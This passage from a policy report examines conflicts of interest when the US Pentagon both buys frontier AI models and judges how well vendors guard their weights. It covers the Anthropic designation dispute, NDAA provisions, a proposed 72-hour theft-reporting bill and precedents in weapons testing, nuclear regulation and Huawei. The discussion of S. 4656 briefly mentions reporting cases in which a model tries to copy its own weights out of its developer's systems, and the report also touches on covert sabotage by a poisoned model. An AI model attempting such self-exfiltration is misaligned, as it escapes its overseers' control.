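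There is stronger evidence that the designation was a means of pressure. Hegseth tied it to a deadline for signing a contract, announced it before anyone had written the risk assessment, and extended it to dealings unrelated to military systems. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to extend it that way. Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

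If Anthropic had signed, Claude's weights would have been the same the next day, and the company could still have trained a poisoned successor. Any danger of covert sabotage would therefore have remained. Signing would have removed the openly stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which seem to have been what the Pentagon objected to.

The treatment of Grok supports the same conclusion. News that the Pentagon would run Grok on classified networks came eight days before the determination against Anthropic. Reviewers had reportedly warned that Grok was easy to manipulate, while the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March. The difference that best fits both decisions is that xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" and Anthropic had not.

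Both readings may be partly right. Officials who resented Anthropic's public statements could have sincerely come to distrust it, much as auditors become biased towards a client without noticing. Even then, the designation is good evidence that a buyer's interests can make a security judgment harsher. But it concerns a single vendor, and the pressure came from senior political officials, so it doesn't show that technical staff at the NSA or the Defense Information Systems Agency would exaggerate a flaw to help a negotiator.

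A failing verdict from a harsh assessor is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier invented example, half of 100 vendors were secure, and a vendor that failed an independent assessment had only an 11 per cent chance of being secure. Suppose an agency in a dispute fails 60 per cent of secure vendors and 90 per cent of insecure ones. It would fail 30 secure vendors and 45 insecure ones, so a vendor that failed would still have a 40 per cent chance of being secure. The Pentagon did not assess how well Anthropic guards its weights, so the designation should not change anyone's estimate of that.

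### Whether vendors will still admit weaknesses

Anyone assessing the security of a model's weights depends heavily on what the developer reveals. The developer's engineers know which old server still holds a copy of the weights, which access logs nobody reads and which contractor has more access than it needs. An inspector with a few weeks on site may find some of this, but would learn much more if the engineers volunteered it.

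The dispute gives developers several reasons to be careful about what they volunteer. Amodei admitted a weakness, based on the company's own testing, when he explained that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns. Those vendors may have had better models or different principles, or they may have kept quiet.

Michael also used things Anthropic had said in private. He described its suggestion that the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception as a demand for an "approval role", and he treated an executive's question to a contractor as a reason to fear sabotage. A company's lawyers would notice this and might advise engineers to answer an assessor's questions accurately and add nothing.

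The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it more dangerous for developers to report security weaknesses. If motive doesn't matter, a developer that reports a weakness in how it controls changes to its weights has described a way for "any person" to manipulate its product, and a written report would be evidence the Pentagon could use against it. Most developers probably have such weaknesses, so the law would give the Pentagon wide discretion over which of them to act against.

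Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Suppose a designation would cost a developer $3 billion, and the government's help in fixing a flaw would be worth $30 million to it. The developer would do better to hide the flaw if admitting it raised the chance of a designation by more than one percentage point. The public would want it to report the flaw even if the added risk of designation were much higher, because most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

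Vendors also have reasons to remain fairly open. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a term and, in Judge Lin's view, for criticising it in public, but it is not known to have punished any developer for privately disclosing a security flaw. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" might therefore decide that it can safely discuss its weak points, and a developer facing state hackers has much to gain from the NSA's advice. Hiding a flaw is also risky, because an agency that discovers it later will have a better reason for distrust than the Pentagon had in March.

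Direct evidence is scarce. In the California case, trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. Both groups supported Anthropic and were concerned mainly with contracts and public debate. Neither described a company that had withheld a weakness from a government assessor.

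Such withholding would be hard to detect. A developer that has become more guarded may still answer every question and pass every inspection while reporting fewer flaws, and officials could easily mistake the decline for better security. If the agency wanted to keep the product, it would have little reason to look further.

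## Purchasing power as a means of improving weight security

A developer that wants to sell to the government has to accept the government's terms, which could include letting officials inspect how it protects its model weights. This is the best argument for making the buyer the inspector despite its conflict of interest. Since December 2025, Congress has passed a defence act that uses the Pentagon's purchases to improve AI security, President Trump has issued two directives on advanced models, and senators have proposed two bills. These measures differ in how much discretion they give to offices that want the models in use.

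### What a buyer can do

An agency without a contract usually needs an invitation or a law to inspect a private company, but a buyer can make access a condition of the sale. The Pentagon writes the terms of its other transaction agreements largely from scratch, so in July 2025 it could have asked, without a new law, for the right to inspect all four developers' training clusters, though they might have refused.

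Defence and intelligence agencies also have information that private auditors lack. The NSA may know which foreign hacking group is trying to break into a developer, what tools the group uses and whether it has recruited an employee. An inspector who knows this can concentrate on the defences that real attackers will test.

A buyer can also refuse to pay. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for one part of the 2026 defence act, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement rules give vendors a market incentive to prevent theft of their models.

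The 2025 awards were probably too small to create much of an incentive. If protecting weights against state hackers cost a developer $500 million, for example, it wouldn't do so just to keep an award worth at most $200 million. Excluding a developer from all defence work is a stronger threat, since Anthropic expected such measures to cost it billions of dollars. But officials may hesitate to exclude a developer over a security flaw, and the threat gives developers a reason to hide flaws.

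A smaller penalty might work better. If the Pentagon withheld 10 per cent of a $200 million award until the developer fixed a flaw, the developer would have $20 million to gain from fixing it, and the Pentagon could keep using the model. That might persuade a developer to delete unnecessary copies of its weights or let fewer employees read them, though not to rebuild a data centre.

Purchasing power works only on companies that sell to the government. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it gave up most of its ability to set terms for protecting Claude's weights, which are among the weights a foreign government would most want to steal. The NSA may have kept some influence through whatever agreement covers its use of Mythos.

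### The 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. Its most important provision on weights, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a framework of security standards for the AI it acquires and then make its contractors follow them. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls this "an important first".

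Section 1513 should reach the training cluster, which most existing checks miss, because it covers an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, including the model weights. It applies to any company with a contract "or other agreement", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by using other transaction agreements. A developer might still argue that the Pentagon bought access to a service without acquiring the model behind it. The Pentagon will have to settle that point in its rules.

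FedRAMP and CMMC base contractors' security requirements on the sensitivity of the government's information, whereas section 1513 requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. A model could therefore need strong protection even if the Pentagon used it only to summarise public documents. This standard accounts for some of the harm a theft would do outside the Pentagon, which a buyer would otherwise have little reason to consider.

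The strictest requirements, for the models that the most capable attackers want most, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's networks for intelligence and military command. This is a higher goal than that of the standards Anthropic and xAI published in 2025, which mainly addressed non-state attackers.

The Pentagon keeps a lot of discretion, however. It must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow the development and deployment of AI, and the act includes no method for comparing the two. Hegseth had already decided, as general policy, that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Officials who share that view could write a weak framework and still comply with the law.

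Congress also left open who would inspect the developers and what would happen to one that failed. It wants the framework to build on existing programmes such as CMMC as far as feasible. If the Pentagon does this, outside assessors could inspect developers, and a developer that failed could become ineligible for a contract. But contractors choose and pay CMMC assessors, so using them would replace the buyer's conflict of interest with the one that affected pollution auditors in Gujarat.

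The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) mainly covers how the Pentagon protects the AI it uses. It requires a department-wide security policy to address tampering, attacks through suppliers and "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers. This policy should help protect copies of the weights on government networks, but it doesn't require anyone to examine a developer's cluster.

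Section 1512 also orders the Pentagon to review its own AI security practices and report to Congress on the gaps and any new powers the Pentagon needs. If the Pentagon wanted authority to inspect developers, it could ask for it in that report.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets up a team to assess AI models and puts it under the head of the CDAO, the Pentagon's main buyer of AI. The team's purpose includes the "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of models.

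The team must create a standard way to assess models that covers performance, testing and security requirements, including FedRAMP. Section 1533 doesn't mention weights. It reserves places on the team for information and acquisition officials but not for the NSA, although the defense secretary can add members. The team must also arrange for the Pentagon to use other agencies' assessments. The Pentagon could then use an assessment from an agency with less of a stake, such as CAISI, but it could also adopt a lenient one, as happened when agencies relied on the Justice Department's approval of GCC High.

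### The act's deadlines

| Due | Task | Who in Congress must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team (section 1533) | Defence committees, within 30 days of completion |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | No separate notice required |
| 16 June 2026 | Give an update on the framework for contractors (section 1513) | Defence committees |
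| 31 August 2026 | Report on the Pentagon's AI security practices (section 1512) | Armed Services committees |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the standard way of assessing models (section 1533) | Defence committees, within 30 days of completion |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems (section 1533) | Defence committees, within 30 days of completion |
| No date | Finish the framework for contractors and put it into contracts (section 1513) | No notice required on completion |

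The first four deadlines have passed, but none of the three sections requires the Pentagon to publish what it produced, so the public may not know whether it met them. In October 2026, two senators were proposing a law to give the Pentagon more information about how developers protect their models, which is indirect evidence that binding rules for contractors were not yet in place.

The Pentagon has no deadline for the section 1513 framework, the most important task for weight security. It had to report its progress to Congress by June 2026, but it could have met that requirement by saying it had hardly begun. The required briefings on the assessment team are also weaker than they look, because the Pentagon has to give one only after it completes a task. If it misses a deadline, the committees have to ask for a briefing.

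### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns what advanced models can do to computer systems. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

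Under a voluntary arrangement, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence or permit. It also provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against disloyal insiders, but these conditions apply only to the government's access, not to the developer's own systems.

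Testers could therefore find that a model is extremely good at breaking into networks, and no one would be required to check whether a thief could copy its weights. That finding would be a strong reason to inspect the developer, since the weights would be unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The order doesn't direct the government to use the NSA's list to choose which developers to inspect first, but the government could do so.

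The NSA has a stake in which models it lists as capable because it may want to use them itself, as it did with Mythos. Calling a model capable gives the agency a reason to seek early access, so this interest should bias it toward listing models. That bias would do little harm to weight security, and would help if listing a model led to an inspection.

### The national security memorandum of 5 June 2026

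Three days later, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the agencies that buy AI for military and intelligence work to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay", and to revise their purchasing procedures by early October so they can bring in models quickly from several vendors.

The same agencies had the same 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships can include sharing intelligence about attackers, helping to vet employees, improving data-centre security and holding joint red-team exercises. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA run them through the NSA's AI Security Center. Lawfare notes that Congress had given the centre a basis in law in the previous year's defence act.

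A partnership like this could give both the NSA and the developer the best available evidence about weight security if NSA specialists tried to copy a model's weights using the methods of a foreign intelligence service. But the memorandum refers to "AI red-team exercises", which could also mean prompting a model to misbehave, and that would not test how the developer guards its weights.

Because the partnerships are voluntary, a developer can refuse to join or keep its weakest systems out of an exercise. The memorandum doesn't require developers to fix the weaknesses found, or agencies to consider the results before buying. However, engineers may be more open with a partner than with an inspector. They would be more open still if the government promised not to use what it learned against the company, but the memorandum doesn't include this promise. After the dispute with Anthropic, a developer's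 lawyers would probably want such a promise in writing.

The White House memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, so a single bad inspection wouldn't be enough to trigger this requirement. One of those policies is that no company or adversary should be able to disable or secretly modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. That policy was probably written with disputes like Anthropic's in mind, but an agency could also apply it to a developer that repeatedly left its weights open to tampering. Applying it to theft would be harder, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't affect the government's system. But the memorandum also calls for measures to protect the confidentiality of AI systems, which an agency might stretch to cover theft.

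An agency head who doesn't want to end a contract can grant an exception for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security. The more an agency depends on a vendor, the easier it is to make that case. FedRAMP gave a similar reason for approving GCC High, noting that agencies were already using it.

The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and can't delegate the task. This makes one person answerable for the decision. But both advisers work for the president who ordered the rapid adoption of AI, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

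### Reporting a theft within 72 hours

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on the same day as the executive order. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report any actual or attempted theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to report cases in which a model tried to copy its own weights out of their systems. The Pentagon would have to add these requirements to existing agreements within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

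The bill would cover any model the contractor develops or hosts, including those it doesn't sell to the Pentagon. The contractor would have to report a break-in at its training cluster even if the attacker never touched the government's copy. The report would have to describe how the attacker got in, whether anyone had copied or altered the weights, and how the contractor was responding.

A theft report would go through several offices:

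1. The developer reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.
2. The defense secretary sends the report to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the Pentagon's chief information officer, the acquisition under secretary, the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command.
3. Within seven days of receiving the first report, the secretary notifies the Armed Services committees of both houses.

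The first recipient is a poor choice. Emil Michael now holds that post. He also runs the Barrier Removal Board, and he wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating its contract. A report of stolen weights would therefore go first to an official with strong reasons to keep a favoured model in service, or to use the report against a vendor that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

The other recipients would make it harder for the under secretary to ignore a report. The NSA would see it and could judge the damage itself. The notice to Congress has a fixed deadline, so the committees should hear of a theft within ten days of the developer discovering it. But the bill sets no deadline for passing the report to the NSA, and every office the bill names is part of the Pentagon. CAISI would see the report only if the secretary chose to send it.

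The defense secretary would also decide which models count as frontier models under the bill, after consulting the CDAO and, where appropriate, the commerce secretary. If the secretary left a vendor's models off the list, that vendor would not have to report. This seems unlikely for a company as prominent as OpenAI, but the bill would be stronger if it defined frontier models by their capabilities.

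A developer can report only the thefts it notices, and a skilled spy will try to leave no trace. The bill partly makes up for this by also requiring reports of serious weaknesses. The deadline for these reports is unclear because one part of the bill allows 72 hours for weaknesses related to theft of the weights, and another allows seven days for flaws that could let someone extract a model.

Reporting a weakness could also be risky for the developer. The bill would protect trade secrets in the reports, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using a report to justify a supply chain risk designation. A developer might therefore delay deciding that a weakness was serious. But if reporting were compulsory, admitting a flaw would make a developer stand out less, and a developer that hid a theft would be breaking its contract.

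The bill doesn't specify a penalty for a developer that loses its weights or require the Pentagon to stop using the stolen model. Continuing to use the model is sensible after a simple theft, because giving it up wouldn't recover the stolen copy. It is less sensible if the theft revealed that an attacker could also alter the weights, since the Pentagon's next version might then be unsafe.

S. 4656 would also require a senior official to give written approval for the Pentagon's most dangerous uses of AI, after testing and legal review, and usually to notify Congress 15 days beforehand. The required review would cover how the system performs under attack but not how its developer protects the weights. The approving official could be an under secretary who is also responsible for speeding up deployment.

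### Certifying security every 90 days

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would require developers with AI deals worth $100 million or more to give the Pentagon information about their security measures, including who has access to their model weights. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and serious weaknesses within seven days.

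Unlike reports of theft, regular disclosure can alert officials to a danger before anyone exploits it. If a developer disclosed that 2,000 employees could read its weights, an assessor could ask why so many needed access. If the number rose to 3,000 by the next certificate, the assessor could ask what had changed.

Certificates are still the developer's own account, and the bill is not reported to require anyone to check them, whereas CMMC requires checks for some contractors. A certificate does commit the company to a specific claim. If the claim was knowingly false and affected a payment, the Justice Department might be able to bring a fraud case. That would involve an office outside the Pentagon, but not necessarily a neutral one. The Justice Department has already cited the Pentagon's need for Grok in asking a court to dismiss a pollution case against xAI.

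The $100 million threshold might exclude important vendors. The four awards of 2025 had ceilings of $200 million, so all four developers would meet the threshold if the ceiling counted, but they might not if only money spent counted. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed what it pays under the classified agreements of May 2026, and a developer that supplied a powerful model cheaply could fall below the threshold. The value of a contract is a poor measure of how much damage a theft would do, because OpenAI's weights would be just as useful to a thief if the Pentagon had paid $1 for access.

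The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the regulations, leaving many of the details to the department. Banks told Vincent that it would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". More information would help an assessor who wanted to find problems, but it would do less to persuade an official who preferred not to act on them.

### The 2027 defence act

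The Senate sent S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it. That bill and the October proposal will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could instead try to add parts of them to the defence act for 2027, which is the usual route for smaller defence measures.

The House passed its version of that act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The contents were still in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

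Several proposals for the 2027 act address AI security, but they would do little to make the buyer inspect vendors more strictly. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026. One would create a programme for reporting and fixing security incidents and weaknesses in AI systems within the Pentagon. Another would have the CDAO set up a "Rapid Deployment Framework" covering the security, authorization and deployment of models on the department's AI platforms. The framework would give the CDAO, the main buyer, still more control over security decisions in a programme meant to speed up deployment.

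The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), offered by Representative Ronny Jackson, would have the Pentagon write guidance on protecting AI contractors from spies and disloyal employees. The guidance would cover vetting staff, limiting access and watching for unusual activity, and would be expressly voluntary for contractors. The Pentagon would report to Congress by July 2028.

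Senators Adam Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration over foreign threats and AI security risks, and the Senate set it aside for possible later consideration. The amendment may be part of an effort described in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Competition law can make rival companies wary of working together, so an exemption might let OpenAI and Google warn each other more freely about an attack. That could improve weight security without relying on a buyer's judgment.

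### How much discretion the buyer keeps

| Measure | Who judges the information | What a bad result requires | Does the judge's organisation want the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon, reviewing itself | A report to Congress | Yes |
| Section 1513 | Whoever the Pentagon's rules appoint | Whatever those rules provide | Yes, unless the rules appoint outsiders |
| Section 1533 | A team led by the CDAO | Nothing specified | Yes |
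| Executive order of 2 June | The NSA, on hacking ability only | No new duty for the developer | Probably |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing specified | Yes |
| NSPM-11 contract rule | The head of the agency that buys | End the contract or grant an exception | Yes |
| S. 4656 theft reports | Several Pentagon offices | Notice to Congress within seven days | Yes |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | The Pentagon | No consequence reported | Yes |

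S. 4656 would limit the buyer's discretion the most. Once the secretary had listed a model, neither the developer nor the Pentagon could lawfully keep a known theft from the Armed Services committees. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would also make its 90-day certificates mandatory, but officials would still choose how carefully to read them. Section 1513 could become stricter than either, because it is already law and is meant to require strong defences before a theft happens. For now, the Pentagon decides how strong those defences must be and when the rules take effect.

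The assessment team and NSPM-11 leave most of the judgment to organisations that have orders to deploy AI quickly. These organisations may still judge well. The NSA, for example, has good reasons to care about foreign spies and could press a developer hard in a private exercise. But an outsider couldn't tell whether an agency was being demanding or friendly with a developer.

Notifying Congress makes a theft harder to hide, but it doesn't equip the committees to judge security. They have few people who could inspect a training cluster, and their members may also want the military to adopt AI quickly. Congress itself told the Pentagon, in section 1513, to weigh the drawbacks of delay. The committees would be better placed to ask why an official accepted a known risk than to find a weakness the Pentagon's assessors missed.

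The Pentagon could write the 72-hour duty into its next agreement with OpenAI or Google without waiting for either bill. It could also ask for a list of everyone who can read the weights and withhold part of the payment until NSA specialists have inspected the training cluster.

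## Separating the assessor from the buyer

One remedy for a buyer's bias is to give the assessment to someone who isn't buying. Governments have tried versions of this with weapons, nuclear reactors and telephone networks. The assessors judged whether equipment worked or was safe, not whether a thief could copy something valuable from its maker, but the conflicts of interest were similar.

### The Pentagon's testing office

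In the early 1980s the armed services tested weapons they had developed and wanted to buy. A congressional aide quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* compared the Pentagon to students who write and grade their own exams. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (June 1983), the Pentagon's reports to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. GAO also worried that officials paid too little attention to test results when a programme had high national priority.

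Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that year. GAO later explained that conflicts of interest among the officials who bought weapons had led to inadequate tests, and that troops had received systems that performed poorly.

The services still run most of the tests, but the office checks their plans, watches the tests and writes its own evaluation for the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until Congress has that evaluation. The president can dismiss the director but, under the U.S. Code, must tell both houses of Congress why.

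POGO, a watchdog group that supports the office, credits it in *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again* with helping to find important flaws in the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. It is hard to say how many bad weapons the office has kept out of service, because the Pentagon can buy a weapon despite a bad evaluation.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. He wrote in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that functions not required by statute were slowing the delivery of the best systems to the troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the staff would fall from 94 to 46. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*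 thought the cut might get weapons into use faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office went from 89 authorised civilian positions to 30, then back up to 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment programme, the part whose work is closest to weight security, fell from ten positions to five, then recovered to nine. The number of military programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for other reasons.

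A letter from members of the armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes more of GAO's findings. Some of the remaining staff had to cover types of weapon they knew little about. For about two months they had trouble overseeing programmes because they couldn't access test data held by a contractor whose support Hegseth had ended. GAO warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The letter also complains that all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

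The law gave the office's director some protection but did not protect its staff or budget, so Hegseth could weaken the office without abolishing it. Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by telling the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the secretary still makes the first estimate of how much that is.

GAO also found signs that the services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid the office's tests. The Pentagon's four AI awards in 2025 were prototype agreements too. An office that inspected AI developers would therefore need authority over every kind of agreement, or buyers could choose one it didn't cover.

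### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. A history published by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the two jobs came into conflict.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. When they let the cooling water escape through a break, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict accidents.

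According to the NRC, the commission tried to keep the tests secret from the public and withheld information about them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, power companies wanted faster licences, and the commission's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. The commission had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder.

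The commission's safety staff took the results seriously and used them in writing new rules. The bias affected how much research the commission paid for beforehand and who heard about the results afterwards but, as far as the history shows, it did not distort the staff's findings. An agency that wanted to keep an AI vendor could likewise fund few inspections of the vendor's weight security and classify the reports.

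One critic compared the arrangement to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". In October 1974, President Ford signed a law splitting the commission into an agency for energy research and development and a regulator, the NRC. Both opened in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, presumably hoping that it would approve plants faster. Separation therefore appealed to people who wanted faster approvals as well as to people who wanted safety.

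The NRC had the final say on safety. It claims in its history that developers' priorities could less easily override its judgment. This is plausible, but the NRC is describing itself. An assessor with no stake in a technology can still fail to prevent an accident. The NRC's predecessor had commissioned a study that put the risks of nuclear power very low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary, and two months later about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

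The separation has weakened recently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to promote nuclear technology as well as safety. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal since 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays*. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a board steering the NRC's reform. A president who wants the technology quickly can weaken the independence of even a separate agency with its own statute.

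### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain's telephone companies used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried about the risk to national security. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its own products for flaws. The centre's staff were Huawei employees with the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. It objected in 2013, warning that a "self-policing arrangement" was very unlikely to provide enough assurance, or appear to (quoted in the government's reply, UK Government, 2013). The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

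The government's national security adviser reviewed the centre and recommended leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll. As the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains, employees could see all of Huawei's equipment and code and talk to its engineers. Outsiders would have run into Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The review recommended tighter government control instead:

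- GCHQ would lead the hiring of the centre's senior staff.
- A board chaired by GCHQ, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, would oversee the centre.
- GCHQ would lead a yearly review of the centre's technical work.
- Vetted auditors would check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, it could offer "only limited assurance", according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18.

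The findings for 2019 were worse. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes critical flaws in home and office network equipment that forced telephone companies to take "extraordinary action". Huawei's repair introduced another major flaw, and the government's cyber security centre told the company to rewrite the code completely. The board published these findings while the equipment was still carrying British calls and data. Telephone company representatives sat on the board, and its members, including Huawei's executive, approved the report unanimously.

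Huawei's assessors weren't lenient, even though they were on its payroll and the evidence from Gujarat suggested they would be. One likely reason is that Huawei had little control over their work. Government specialists approved the list of products to test and could check the results. The centre reported each flaw to the government, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei couldn't negotiate over the wording first. In rare cases the government saw the full details before Huawei did.

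The board also had less reason to soften its conclusions because its findings did not automatically force anyone to remove equipment. It reported what it could vouch for and left the decision to ministers. The board had no input when the government changed its policy on Huawei in 2020.

There are other explanations. GCHQ was not buying the equipment, and suspicion of China made it politically easy to criticise Huawei. An American agency would find it harder to publish similar findings about OpenAI or Google. The early verdicts may also have been too generous, although the centre may simply have found more problems as its tools and skills improved.

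Publishing the flaws did not quickly change how Huawei wrote software. The company fixed many individual problems, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in quality during 2020. A contractual matter that year also limited which products the government could choose to test. The board objected. The government would have struggled to notice the problem if nobody had been responsible for monitoring the centre's independence.

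The Huawei centre examined a product, whereas a similar unit inspecting weight security inside an AI developer would examine the developer itself. The inspectors would rarely need to read the weights and shouldn't have a copy, because that would be one more copy to protect.

### Who could assess weight security

Several existing bodies might do this work. None has publicly reported inspecting how a frontier developer protects its weights, so each would need new duties.

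CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious civilian candidate for a separate assessor. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as covering pre-release evaluations and other research. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had run more than 40 evaluations. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that it can test models in classified settings, so at least some of its staff can presumably work with classified information.

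CAISI's expertise is mainly in what models can do. In October 2026 it was working with the company Scale to measure the risk that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls the centre CAISSI. A chemist who can tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent may know nothing about guarding a data centre, so CAISI would have to hire security specialists or borrow them from the NSA.

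CAISI also depends on developers' consent. If a developer refused to let it inspect a training cluster, CAISI could object but has no known power to compel access. The Commerce Department also has an interest in the success of American companies, though a weaker one than the Pentagon's need for a model in combat.

The administration's voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities don't fill the gap. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration settled the details in August 2026. It had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders couldn't check whether the framework addresses developers' own defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence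 instead of trust in institutions.

A separate office inside the Pentagon could have better access to developers and intelligence. It could recruit from the NSA, see reports about foreign hackers, and inspect any developer whose contract allowed it. But it would work for the same secretary as the buyers, and its staff would know from the cuts to the testing office that a secretary could halve their number for slowing deployment. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a minimum staff size in law and giving the director a fixed term.

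Inspectors general and GAO are better suited to checking the assessor than to checking the developer. An inspector general investigates a single department from within. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents from companies, but the defense secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds and must then tell Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

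GAO works for Congress and has no interest in deploying Grok or ChatGPT. Its review of the testing office ran from January to June 2026 and relied on staffing records and interviews. It could use the same methods to investigate whether the Pentagon had inspected any developer, who did the inspections, and whether anyone changed the findings. But it can't make an agency act on its advice. According to the letter that Senator Warren's office released, the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations on weapons testing that GAO made the previous December.

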